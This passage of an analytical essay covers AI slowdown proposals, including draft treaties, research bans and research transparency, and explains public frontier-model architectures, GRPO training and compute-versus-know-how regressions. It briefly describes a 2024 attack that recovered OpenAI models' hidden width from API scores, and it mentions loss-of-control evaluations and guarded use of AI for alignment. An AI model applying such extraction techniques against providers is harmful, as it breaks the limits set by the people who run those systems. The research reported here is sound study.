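| 75% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60% | 15 months | 30 months | 60 months |

Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If the followers slowed to three-quarters of their old pace, the leaders could gain one to two years from a lead of that size, which is the amount he hopes for. But his range is closer to the maximum lead than the average. With the three-month gap that Raschka measured between the best open and closed models, the same slowdown would gain only six months. These estimates also assume that the leaders use up their whole lead. If they wanted to finish three months ahead, they could use only the part of their lead beyond those three months. The estimates also assume steady progress,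 so they would not hold if self-improving AI suddenly sped up progress on either side.

Amodei and Anthropic want to keep f low in several ways. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models, and argues that democracies already have a large lead in it and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Measures against distillation would cut off another source of help, though researchers dispute how much followers depend on it. Better computer security would protect the weights, and was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model.

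Some of these measures would be worth taking even without a slowdown, but a slowdown makes them more urgent. A stolen model goes out of date more slowly when the leading companies slow down, so a thief gains more from it.

The plan also needs safety methods to spread. Amodei's older strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies on other companies adopting safety methods that Anthropic publishes. So he wants safety methods to spread quickly and capability methods to spread slowly. That is possible for some methods, such as a test that detects deception, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Publishing such a method could help trailing companies improve both safety and capability.

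Restricting chips also makes diplomacy harder. The third step depends on China cooperating on safety while the United States limits its supply of chips, partly to keep it behind. China might still agree to share information about accidents, since it would suffer from them too. It has much less reason to accept a shared limit on the pace of development that would keep it in second place. Supporters could reply that the controls give the United States something to trade, but Amodei wants to keep them in place rather than bargain with them.

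In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes the premise behind these arguments, Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain which capabilities China would have to lead in, for how long, or how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter to national power. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

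There is still a case for pacing despite this objection. If a small Chinese lead would not be a disaster, the leading companies could slow down until they had used up their whole advantage, and perhaps let a careful Chinese developer catch up. If even a brief Chinese lead could be decisive, they would have to keep much of their own lead, and a lead of six months or less would leave them very little room to slow down.

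## The view that an agreement must also govern research

Limits on companies or chips do not restrict ideas. Algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same amount of compute, so a fixed cap on compute becomes less restrictive every year. Some researchers therefore think that an agreement must also cover knowledge. Some of them would ban research that makes AI more capable, while others would force companies to publish it.

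Suppose that governments cap training runs at C operations and that methods improve by a factor g each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves as much as a run of

C × gᵗ

operations would have achieved at the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take g to be about 3, going by past trends. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would after two years allow what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, close to the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller computers. If a small cluster needs two years to train a certain model today, after four years of such progress it could train an equally capable one in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor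 of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented their draft treaty at IASEAI'26, a conference on safe and ethical AI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades. The coalition would have to enforce the halt worldwide. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and a joint American-Chinese pause without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

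The draft's limits on compute depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

GPT-3 would fall in the middle band, and V4-Pro would be about ten times over the limit. Each country would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer could hardly break the ban with an undeclared cluster of that size using today's methods.

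The research rules exist to keep that true. They restrict better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over scattered computers, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. A technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. The ban targets work like Moonshot's efficiency gains between K2 and K3. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs in the middle band could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of banned research.

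Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. The United States and China could interview these people, keep track of where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and grant asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might well catch a large project, but Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different approach to AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Even a large project could escape inspection, because the draft requires surprise inspections to have the consent of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its intelligence services, but a treaty meant to last for decades should not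 have to rely on suspicion.

Governments have controlled dangerous knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. Nuclear secrecy also had an advantage that AI secrecy would lack, because someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Anyone with enough chips can use a better training method, which also reduces the number of chips needed.

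In the draft, Scher and colleagues are unusually frank about the drawbacks of their proposal. They say the world would lose some benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also admit that governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and centralise computing, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a serious point about companies, but it will do less to reassure people who mainly fear a government that monitors what scientists think about.

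Neither Washington nor Beijing is ready to sign such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the heavier restrictions as political support grows. Arms control has usually worked this way, but it may take too long here. A ban on training is enough only while existing models can't do much AI research themselves. After that, governments would also have to control what people use the models for, which is much more invasive. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought models had not obviously reached that point. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, the draft already needs stricter rules than it contains.

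### Publishing the research

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run. He found the long run harder to judge, because sharing code and science could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer whose precautions slowed its work or reduced its system's performance might then be unable to win the race. He thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was good in both the short and long run.

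The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the most detailed plan for openness, is designed to get the benefits without the tighter race. It is a story, also called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast. The same non-profit wrote AI 2027, a disaster scenario that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

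*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, sets out the sequence, which begins with the two countries declaring their compute and pausing all new training runs. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and put them in data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects the countries to find 98.5% of chips. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability that the countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of top human experts and use systems at that level, under heavy guard, to work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). They go further only when they are confident in the results, which in the story happens around 2040.

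Meanwhile, companies work under "total research transparency". An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises this as letting anyone see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and architectures, and run the same experiments (Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*). Model weights and customer data would stay secret. Data centres that only serve customers would also stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

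The METR employee's own work shows what open research would change. METR had recently assessed the risk of losing control of AI at several leading companies. It had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. If all research were open, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and engineers at rival companies, who have the skill and motive to catch violations, could report them.

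Openness is also supposed to slow research down. A company that has to publish a better algorithm immediately gains little from finding it, so it will spend less on research. In the online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project called this "a feature, not a bug". Progress would then come mainly from adding chips, which are easier to count than ideas and can be destroyed. If the agreement collapses, each country can disable the computing power that the other has added under it, for instance through kill switches, but it can't disable an algorithm.

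Developers would still have some reasons to make discoveries they could not keep to themselves. One commentator pointed out that researchers like to publish, and that DeepMind and OpenAI attracted people in their early years by letting them publish. Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project reportedly found this persuasive, and agreed that most of the slowdown must come from regulation rather than transparency. Formal models of the race, in which full openness can remove the reason to hurry, therefore cover only part of what Plan A needs.

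Regulation may be slow and clumsy. Another commentator imagined an Indian company that improves its training data to make a chatbot more pleasant and accidentally makes it smarter too. The published description is too vague to reproduce the work from. By the time the American regulator has raised the matter, other companies have copied the idea and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commentator doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The example is hypothetical, and access to the code would help when descriptions are vague, but it shows how hard it would be for governments to judge every small improvement before it spreads.

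### Hiding or sharing

Neither remedy withdraws what is already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but limit further training. A critic in the discussion warned that under Plan A, each newly published technique might also improve old open-weight models, including those on computers outside the agreement. This is probably more worrying than the loss of commercial secrets, because the owners of those computers wouldn't have to follow any safety rules.

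Openness helps a secret project for the same reason. In one branch of the scenario, China hides chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The declared total in early 2029 is equivalent to about 200 million, and roughly half of those do AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the declared research compute. If published methods became three times as efficient each year, the secret project would need just under five years to match what the declared research chips could do at the start. If that tripling took two years, it would need nearly ten. This estimate is crude because it treats chips and ideas as interchangeable, but it shows why Plan A has to slow the discovery of new methods as well as share them. In the team's own model, a secret project would need more than a decade.

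A ban on publication would deny such a project this help, but it would work only if it covered research done on ordinary computers. One participant in the discussion thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, controlling the big data centres would stop most of it, leaving the police to deal with the remaining tenth. But a single powerful idea that needs little compute could defeat either plan.

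Some people prefer a compromise in which American and Chinese researchers work in each other's laboratories but tell nobody else what they find. This would keep new methods from criminals and smaller states. But if the laboratories discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret. The AI Futures Project also argues that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims. It is open to stricter rules if there is political will and a way to reduce that harm. Another compromise, based on Bostrom's distinction, would be to publish safety methods and goals but show capability research only to inspectors. That is close to what METR's embedded evaluators already do. The METR employee expects something like it to be the eventual outcome, though it would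 give outsiders less reason to trust the systems than full transparency would.

A Chinese assessment from June raises doubts about both plans, although it predates Plan A and concerns a different proposal. Anthropic had called that month for a slowdown or pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries did the same and could check on one another. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers argued that outsiders can hardly detect new algorithms and that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups would escape any agreement. They added that models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. They also suspected a commercial motive, since Anthropic had just filed to sell shares, and thought no major state would willingly restrict its own capabilities.

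The last claim is the most important one, and the AI Futures Project disagrees with it. It argues that China has fewer chips and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position, while Amodei's plan would keep it behind. One critic replied that a deal could be good for China and still take some power away from Xi Jinping and his circle. The project answered that losing the race to the United States would endanger them more. Even if this persuades Beijing, an American president would have to agree to give up US secrets and much of the US lead, because those concessions are largely what make the offer attractive to China.

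## How much of the design of frontier models is public

An agreement to hide or share research could affect only what rivals don't already know. Developers of open-weight models have published nearly all of the models' architecture and much of their training method, but they withhold most of the data and training tasks. Closed developers disclose very little about how they build their current models.

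Two flagship models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, show how much design detail is public. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is smaller and dates from August 2025, but it shows how OpenAI designs its models, which the company normally keeps secret.

| | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 61 | 93 |
| Numbers in each token's row | 2,880 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention | half the layers see only the last 128 tokens | every layer compresses older text | 69 layers keep a running summary, 24 see the full text |
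| Routed experts per layer | 128 | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts used per token | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Shared experts (used for every token) | none | 1 | 2 |
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 5 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |

### Attention and the memory it needs

In the attention step, the model turns each token's row into a query, a key and a value, which are shorter rows of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds their values to the token's row, giving more weight to better matches. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. In gpt-oss and V4, the weight that a head puts on token j is

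sⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (Σₖ exp(zₖ) + exp(z′))

where zⱼ measures how well the query matches key j. The extra term z′, called an attention sink, is a number that the model learns. Without it, the weights in each head would have to add up to one even when nothing in the earlier text was relevant.

A language model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory as it generates text. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) explains two common ways to reduce the memory this takes. In grouped-query attention, which gpt-oss uses, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. In latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, the model stores compressed keys and values and expands them when needed. In DeepSeek's tests, latent attention predicted text slightly better than standard multi-head attention, and grouped-query attention slightly worse.

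Even with sharing, long texts take a lot of memory. For each token, a common layout stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each made of 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 4,096 bytes. A model with 61 layers would need about 250 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than three H100 chips can hold.

DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that its new design needs about 2% of that, or roughly five gigabytes. V4-Pro mostly alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind merges every four tokens into one entry and reads the 1,024 entries that a small scoring network, the indexer, picks as most relevant to the current token. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Near the end of a million-token text, the selective layers read 1,024 of about 250,000 entries, and the others read all 7,800 of theirs. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed,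 because nearby words usually matter most.

Moonshot solved this differently in K3. In 69 of its 93 layers, each head keeps a grid of numbers as a running summary of the text. With each new token, the layer fades the old contents and writes in the new information. The grid never grows, so these layers need no more memory for a million tokens than for a thousand. But a grid of fixed size can't preserve every detail, so Moonshot followed every three of these layers with a latent-attention layer that attends to the full text.

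Developers have quickly borrowed such ideas from each other. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced latent attention in those 24 layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The model's indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, uses one indexer for every four sparse-attention layers, according to its model card, as cited in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's running summaries with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

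GLM-5.3-Flash also adopts DeepSeek's new way of connecting layers. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to the token's row. DeepSeek widened the row to four parallel copies and lets each layer mix them. Unrestricted mixing often made training unstable, so DeepSeek required the weights in every row and column of the mixing table to add up to one, which stops the numbers from growing as they pass through the layers. K3 instead lets each layer vary how much it takes from earlier blocks of layers. Raschka reports that this method adds about 4% to the cost of training and brings a small but consistent improvement.

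### How a router chooses experts

After attention comes the feed-forward step, which holds most of the parameters. The engineers behind *GC-MoE K3* describe K3's version closely enough to write it down. For a token with row x, and leaving out a constant scale factor:

sₑ = σ(wₑ · x) for each expert e from 1 to 896

T = the 16 experts with the largest sₑ + bₑ

gₑ = sₑ / Σ sᵢ, where the sum covers the experts in T

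y = S₁(x) + S₂(x) + U · norm( Σ gₑ Eₑ(Dx) ), where the sum covers the experts in T

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. D halves the width of the token's row before it goes to the routed experts Eₑ, and U restores the full width afterwards. "Norm" rescales the combined result to a standard size. S₁ and S₂ are the two shared experts, which probably learn common patterns so that the routed experts don't each have to learn them.

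The term bₑ balances the load across experts. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and if one expert gets too many tokens, the other chips have to wait for it. Suppose one place is left and two experts have scores of 0.60 and 0.58. If the second expert has been underused and its b is 0.05 higher, the router picks it. Its output is still weighted by its real score of 0.58, because b affects only the choice. During V4's training, b moves in steps of 0.001, up for underused experts and down for overused ones. Moonshot calculates b directly from the distribution of scores in each batch, aiming to give each expert one token in 56.

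V4's router works in much the same way but uses a different function to turn matches into scores. In V4's first three layers, a fixed rule rather than a learned one assigns experts by the token's number in the vocabulary.

The published sizes are enough to calculate how many parameters K3 uses. Each routed expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in total. Of K3's 93 layers, 92 have 896 of these experts each, and the other has an ordinary feed-forward step.

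| Part of K3 | All parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 billion | 48.6 billion |
| Shared experts | 12.2 billion | 12.2 billion |
| Routers and the tables D and U | 5.3 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Attention and everything else | about 38 billion | about 38 billion |
| Total | about 2,778 billion | about 104 billion |

The first three rows follow from the published dimensions. The fourth is what remains of the 104.2 billion active parameters that Moonshot AI reports, and the four rows add up to almost exactly the 2.78 trillion total that Moonshot reports. So the routed experts hold 98% of K3's parameters but make up less than half of the parameters that process any one token. Moonshot can store a great deal in the experts without running all of them for every token.

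### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek has also published its method for reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematics and made it widely known in January 2025 with its R1 model, a few months after OpenAI had released o1 without explaining how it trained it. The model makes G attempts at a task, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. Training first works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

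Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then adjusts the parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = (1/G) Σ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

averaged over many tasks. Here ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability it had when the model made the attempt. Raising J makes good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip limits how far a single batch can push the model: if ε is 0.2, a good attempt earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely. The last term penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

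If one of four attempts passes its tests and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Older methods trained a second large network to predict how well the model would do, and compared each attempt with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

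If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Useful tasks are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, it begins to solve the old tasks every time and developers need harder ones, so even a complete published set would become much less useful over time.

For V4, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then merged more than ten of these in-house specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model writes an answer, the relevant specialist computes its own probabilities for every next token, and training moves the merged model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

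Other developers use the same two stages. Moonshot trained nine specialists for K3, covering three domains at three levels of effort, and merged them in a similar way, according to notes on Moonshot AI's release. The Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialists for its latest model, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

### What developers leave out

The releases are unevenly detailed, and the gaps are mostly in the same places:

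| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | full | full | full |
| Pretraining text | 33 trillion tokens, kinds of text, no shares | method of collecting it, no datasets | "trillions" of tokens, broad topics |
| Optimiser and settings | named, with learning rates and batch sizes | named, with stages of text length | withheld |
| Reinforcement-learning method | GRPO, then merging of specialists | specialists, then merging | similar to o3's, no details |
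| Reinforcement-learning tasks | domains, no task set | how Moonshot makes them, no task set | withheld |
| Infrastructure code | some low-level code | sandboxes, attention, communication between experts | code to run the model, not to train it |
| Weights | published | published | published |

DeepSeek describes its training data too generally for a rival to copy it. It put "a particular emphasis" on long documents, preferred scientific papers and technical reports, and removed web pages that software had generated in bulk, but it withholds the proportions. Those proportions can matter. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix" as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves models.

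Selecting the text is a large job. For Solar Open 2, Upstage started with 20 trillion tokens and used measures of quality and rarity to cut them to 10 trillion. Moonshot described how it collected K3's data but did not release the data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody could rebuild K3 from scratch as a result.

Developers could publish more. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI releases the training data and code of its OLMo models, though Raschka notes that these models don't reach the top of the leaderboards. For a company, listing the sources of its training data would help competitors and might give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit.

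The reports include some failures, which can help a rival as much as the successes by saving it expensive experiments. DeepSeek warns that plain mixing between parallel rows becomes unstable in deep networks. Moonshot found that starting K3's image-reading part from an existing pre-trained model caused sudden jumps in training, while training it from scratch avoided them and worked about as well. However, neither company has published a full record of what it tried.

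### What outsiders know about closed models

Official statements about closed models are brief. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 is a transformer, and Google has described Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as mixture-of-experts transformers. Neither company gave the number of layers, experts or parameters. Anthropic's system cards for its earlier Claude models cover abilities and safety tests but not architecture. When OpenAI published the loss of its recent models in November, Raschka welcomed the "rare transparency" but wished it had included the training compute too. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs rather than better methods.

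The release of gpt-oss is stronger evidence, because anyone can inspect the model. OpenAI, which keeps most of its models closed, built it largely from familiar parts: grouped-query attention, a sliding window over recent text, and a mixture of experts. Some of its less common details soon helped a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, train its flagship model, V4. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's 2025 work for V4's attention sink and for capping extreme values inside the experts, one of the two fixes that stopped sudden jumps in V4's loss.

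The gpt-oss release shows what OpenAI considered good enough to publish in mid-2025, but not how it built its best models at the time, since a company that lets rivals inspect a model has a strong reason to leave out its most valuable ideas. OpenAI said it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3, so the methods probably overlapped somewhat, though the similarity may not extend to the architecture. The release is also now more than a year old.

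Outsiders can also try to infer a model's design from its behavior. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact row width of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. A model's last step turns a row of d numbers into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways, however large the vocabulary is. The researchers collected enough scores to count these ways, which gave them the width. The attack revealed only the width and the last layer, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make it harder.

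A model's price is weak evidence of its size. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch and charges $10 for K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of layers and the same base. More efficient attention can lower the price, but so can a smaller profit margin or a wish to win customers.

Outsiders can misjudge a model's design even when its developer has published accurate information about it. Before releasing K3's weights, Moonshot announced the model's total size and number of experts, which is more than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic usually disclose. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, which appeared before the weights were released, still estimated 50 billion active parameters, less than half the real number. The estimate probably came from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896, which gives exactly 50 billion. That calculation treats the whole model as routed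 experts and overlooks the attention layers and shared experts that process every token.

Rumours are even less reliable. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Alessio Fanelli thought that running GPT-4 would take 3.5 terabytes of memory, which implies about 1.75 trillion parameters at two bytes each. The figure seems to come from an unconfirmed leak. Other outsiders had used published scaling rules to estimate 1.1 trillion, and OpenAI has confirmed neither number.

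### One skeleton or hidden departures

Some observers think that all frontier developers now use the same basic architecture. The evidence for this is good among open-weight models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a common design in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2: many small experts, a router that picks a few for each token, and a method for balancing the load across experts. When an updated Kimi K2 appeared in late 2025, Raschka (2025) called it "a slightly scaled DeepSeek V3/R1" and credited its gains to data and training recipes.

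Developers have practical reasons to stay close to a known design. Upstage had 480 Nvidia B200 chips and three months to train the first Solar Open, and a failed run would have used up the whole budget. It chose an established architecture to reduce that risk. Some designs also run faster than others, because the chips are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers. Moonshot limited how quickly K3's running summaries can fade, partly so that the whole calculation could be done as these multiplications. Developers that keep their designs secret face the same pressure.

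The models are much less alike in their details. Upstage compared its model with gpt-oss, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), and the only component it found in all five was SiLU, a simple curve inside the feed-forward step. The companies that made K3 and V4 both had a problem with extreme values and solved it differently. K3 has replaced SiLU with a similar curve that levels off for large inputs, which limits the result to 100. V4 keeps SiLU and gets nearly the same limit by capping both of the numbers it multiplies at 10.

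Designs can also change quickly within one company. Upstage's reports on Solar Open and Solar Open 2 came about half a year apart, yet only about 2.3% of the new model's parameters could start from the old model's values. K3 uses running summaries in three-quarters of its layers and has no explicit marking of word order, which Raschka had not seen before in a model at this level. Solar Open 2 and K3 both still alternate attention with mixture-of-experts layers and learn by predicting the next token. "One skeleton" therefore fairly describes the overall plan, but not the details that determine how much a model costs to train and run.

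Alternatively, closed developers may have moved away from this plan since 2025 in ways outsiders cannot see. In the 2024 interview, Fanelli's co-host Shawn Wang already expected the large laboratories to pursue "step-change differences in model architecture" and developers with fewer chips to make small improvements to known techniques. A year later, gpt-oss contained no such step change, though OpenAI could have kept one for its own products. K3 and V4 are also evidence against Wang's prediction about developers with fewer chips, since Chinese developers with limited access to chips have made some of the boldest public changes.

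Because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their designs secret, they could have departed from published architectures without outsiders knowing. This is plausible because public designs are changing quickly. If Moonshot could redesign most of its attention layers between K2 and K3, OpenAI or Anthropic could have done something comparable. The unusually fast fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 is consistent with a new architecture, more compute or better data. The evidence here includes no official statement, leaked design or outside measurement that shows which explanation is right.

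The performance of open models puts a rough upper limit on how much secret architectures could have helped closed models by the summer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Moonshot AI reports 93.5% for K3, 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6% for Anthropic's Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test, K3 scored 56% with tools and Fable 5 scored 63%. A developer could evidently get close to the best closed models of July with a design that is now public. The remaining gap could come from architecture, but it could just as easily come from data, compute or reinforcement learning.

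Frontier models might also depart from public designs in their training recipe. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A company with millions of customers can see which answers they accept and which tasks they abandon, and keep training on that information. A rival that knew exactly how the method works could still lack the customers needed to apply it.

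The convergence reading, that frontier models share broadly the same design, is well supported for the overall architecture of open-weight models, and reasonably well supported for Google's models and for what OpenAI published in 2025. It is an extrapolation for Anthropic's models and the GPT-6 series. The hidden-departure reading, that closed models differ in undisclosed ways, correctly describes how little outsiders know, but there is so far no specific example of such a difference. The distinction matters less than it seems for a developer trying to catch up, because the public architecture is already good enough to build a model near the frontier. The reports most consistently omit the training data and tasks.

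## Whether the lead comes from computing power, data or unpublished methods

A rival who works only from public designs starts at a disadvantage, and how large it is depends on what makes the best models better. If their lead comes mostly from compute, chip controls matter far more than secrecy. If it comes mostly from unpublished methods, a leak could close the gap.

Researchers disagree widely about how much computing power, data and unpublished methods each contribute, partly because they ask different questions. The reasons the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023 may be quite different from the reasons one company was ahead of a rival in the same month. The comparison between rivals matters more for a slowdown, but most of the evidence concerns progress over time.

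### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ stands for methods that everyone had by the time of the model's release, ν for the developer's lasting advantage (its "secret sauce"), and ε for everything else about the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rises by 1 when the score goes from 50% to 73%.

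The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any of the other terms by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. For example, δ rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so shared methods had become 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times, more efficient.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance and company-specific effects explain 14 to 18%. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. Within the same company, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others, which suggests that even the developers can't reliably repeat their best results.

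Compute matters much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to it. The best model of their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with roughly 5,000 times as much training compute. They divide the improvement as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods that everyone had | +0.7 |
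| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 used its compute rather badly.

Methods mattered more for small models. The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold in the major developers' models, and shared methods and company advantages contributed about equally to the drop. A developer that is behind and wants last year's capability at a low price therefore gains a lot from know-how.

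The regression is good evidence that company-specific know-how exists, but its estimates for individual companies are less informative. By its estimates, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. But Microsoft's best-known models of the period, the small Phi series, learned partly from text written by OpenAI's models, so some of this know-how came from another company. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrets matter most here, the estimates are about 10 and 9 times, with margins of error so wide that both companies may have had no advantage.

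Some know-how also gets counted as compute. Keeping thousands of chips busy is hard engineering work, and it gets harder as chips get faster and clusters grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company good at this simply trains bigger models, so outsiders see growth in compute and no progress in methods.

### When the compute figures are guesses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish their training compute. For 16 proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, an independent website, and acknowledged that these were very uncertain. For GPT-4.5, they used a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

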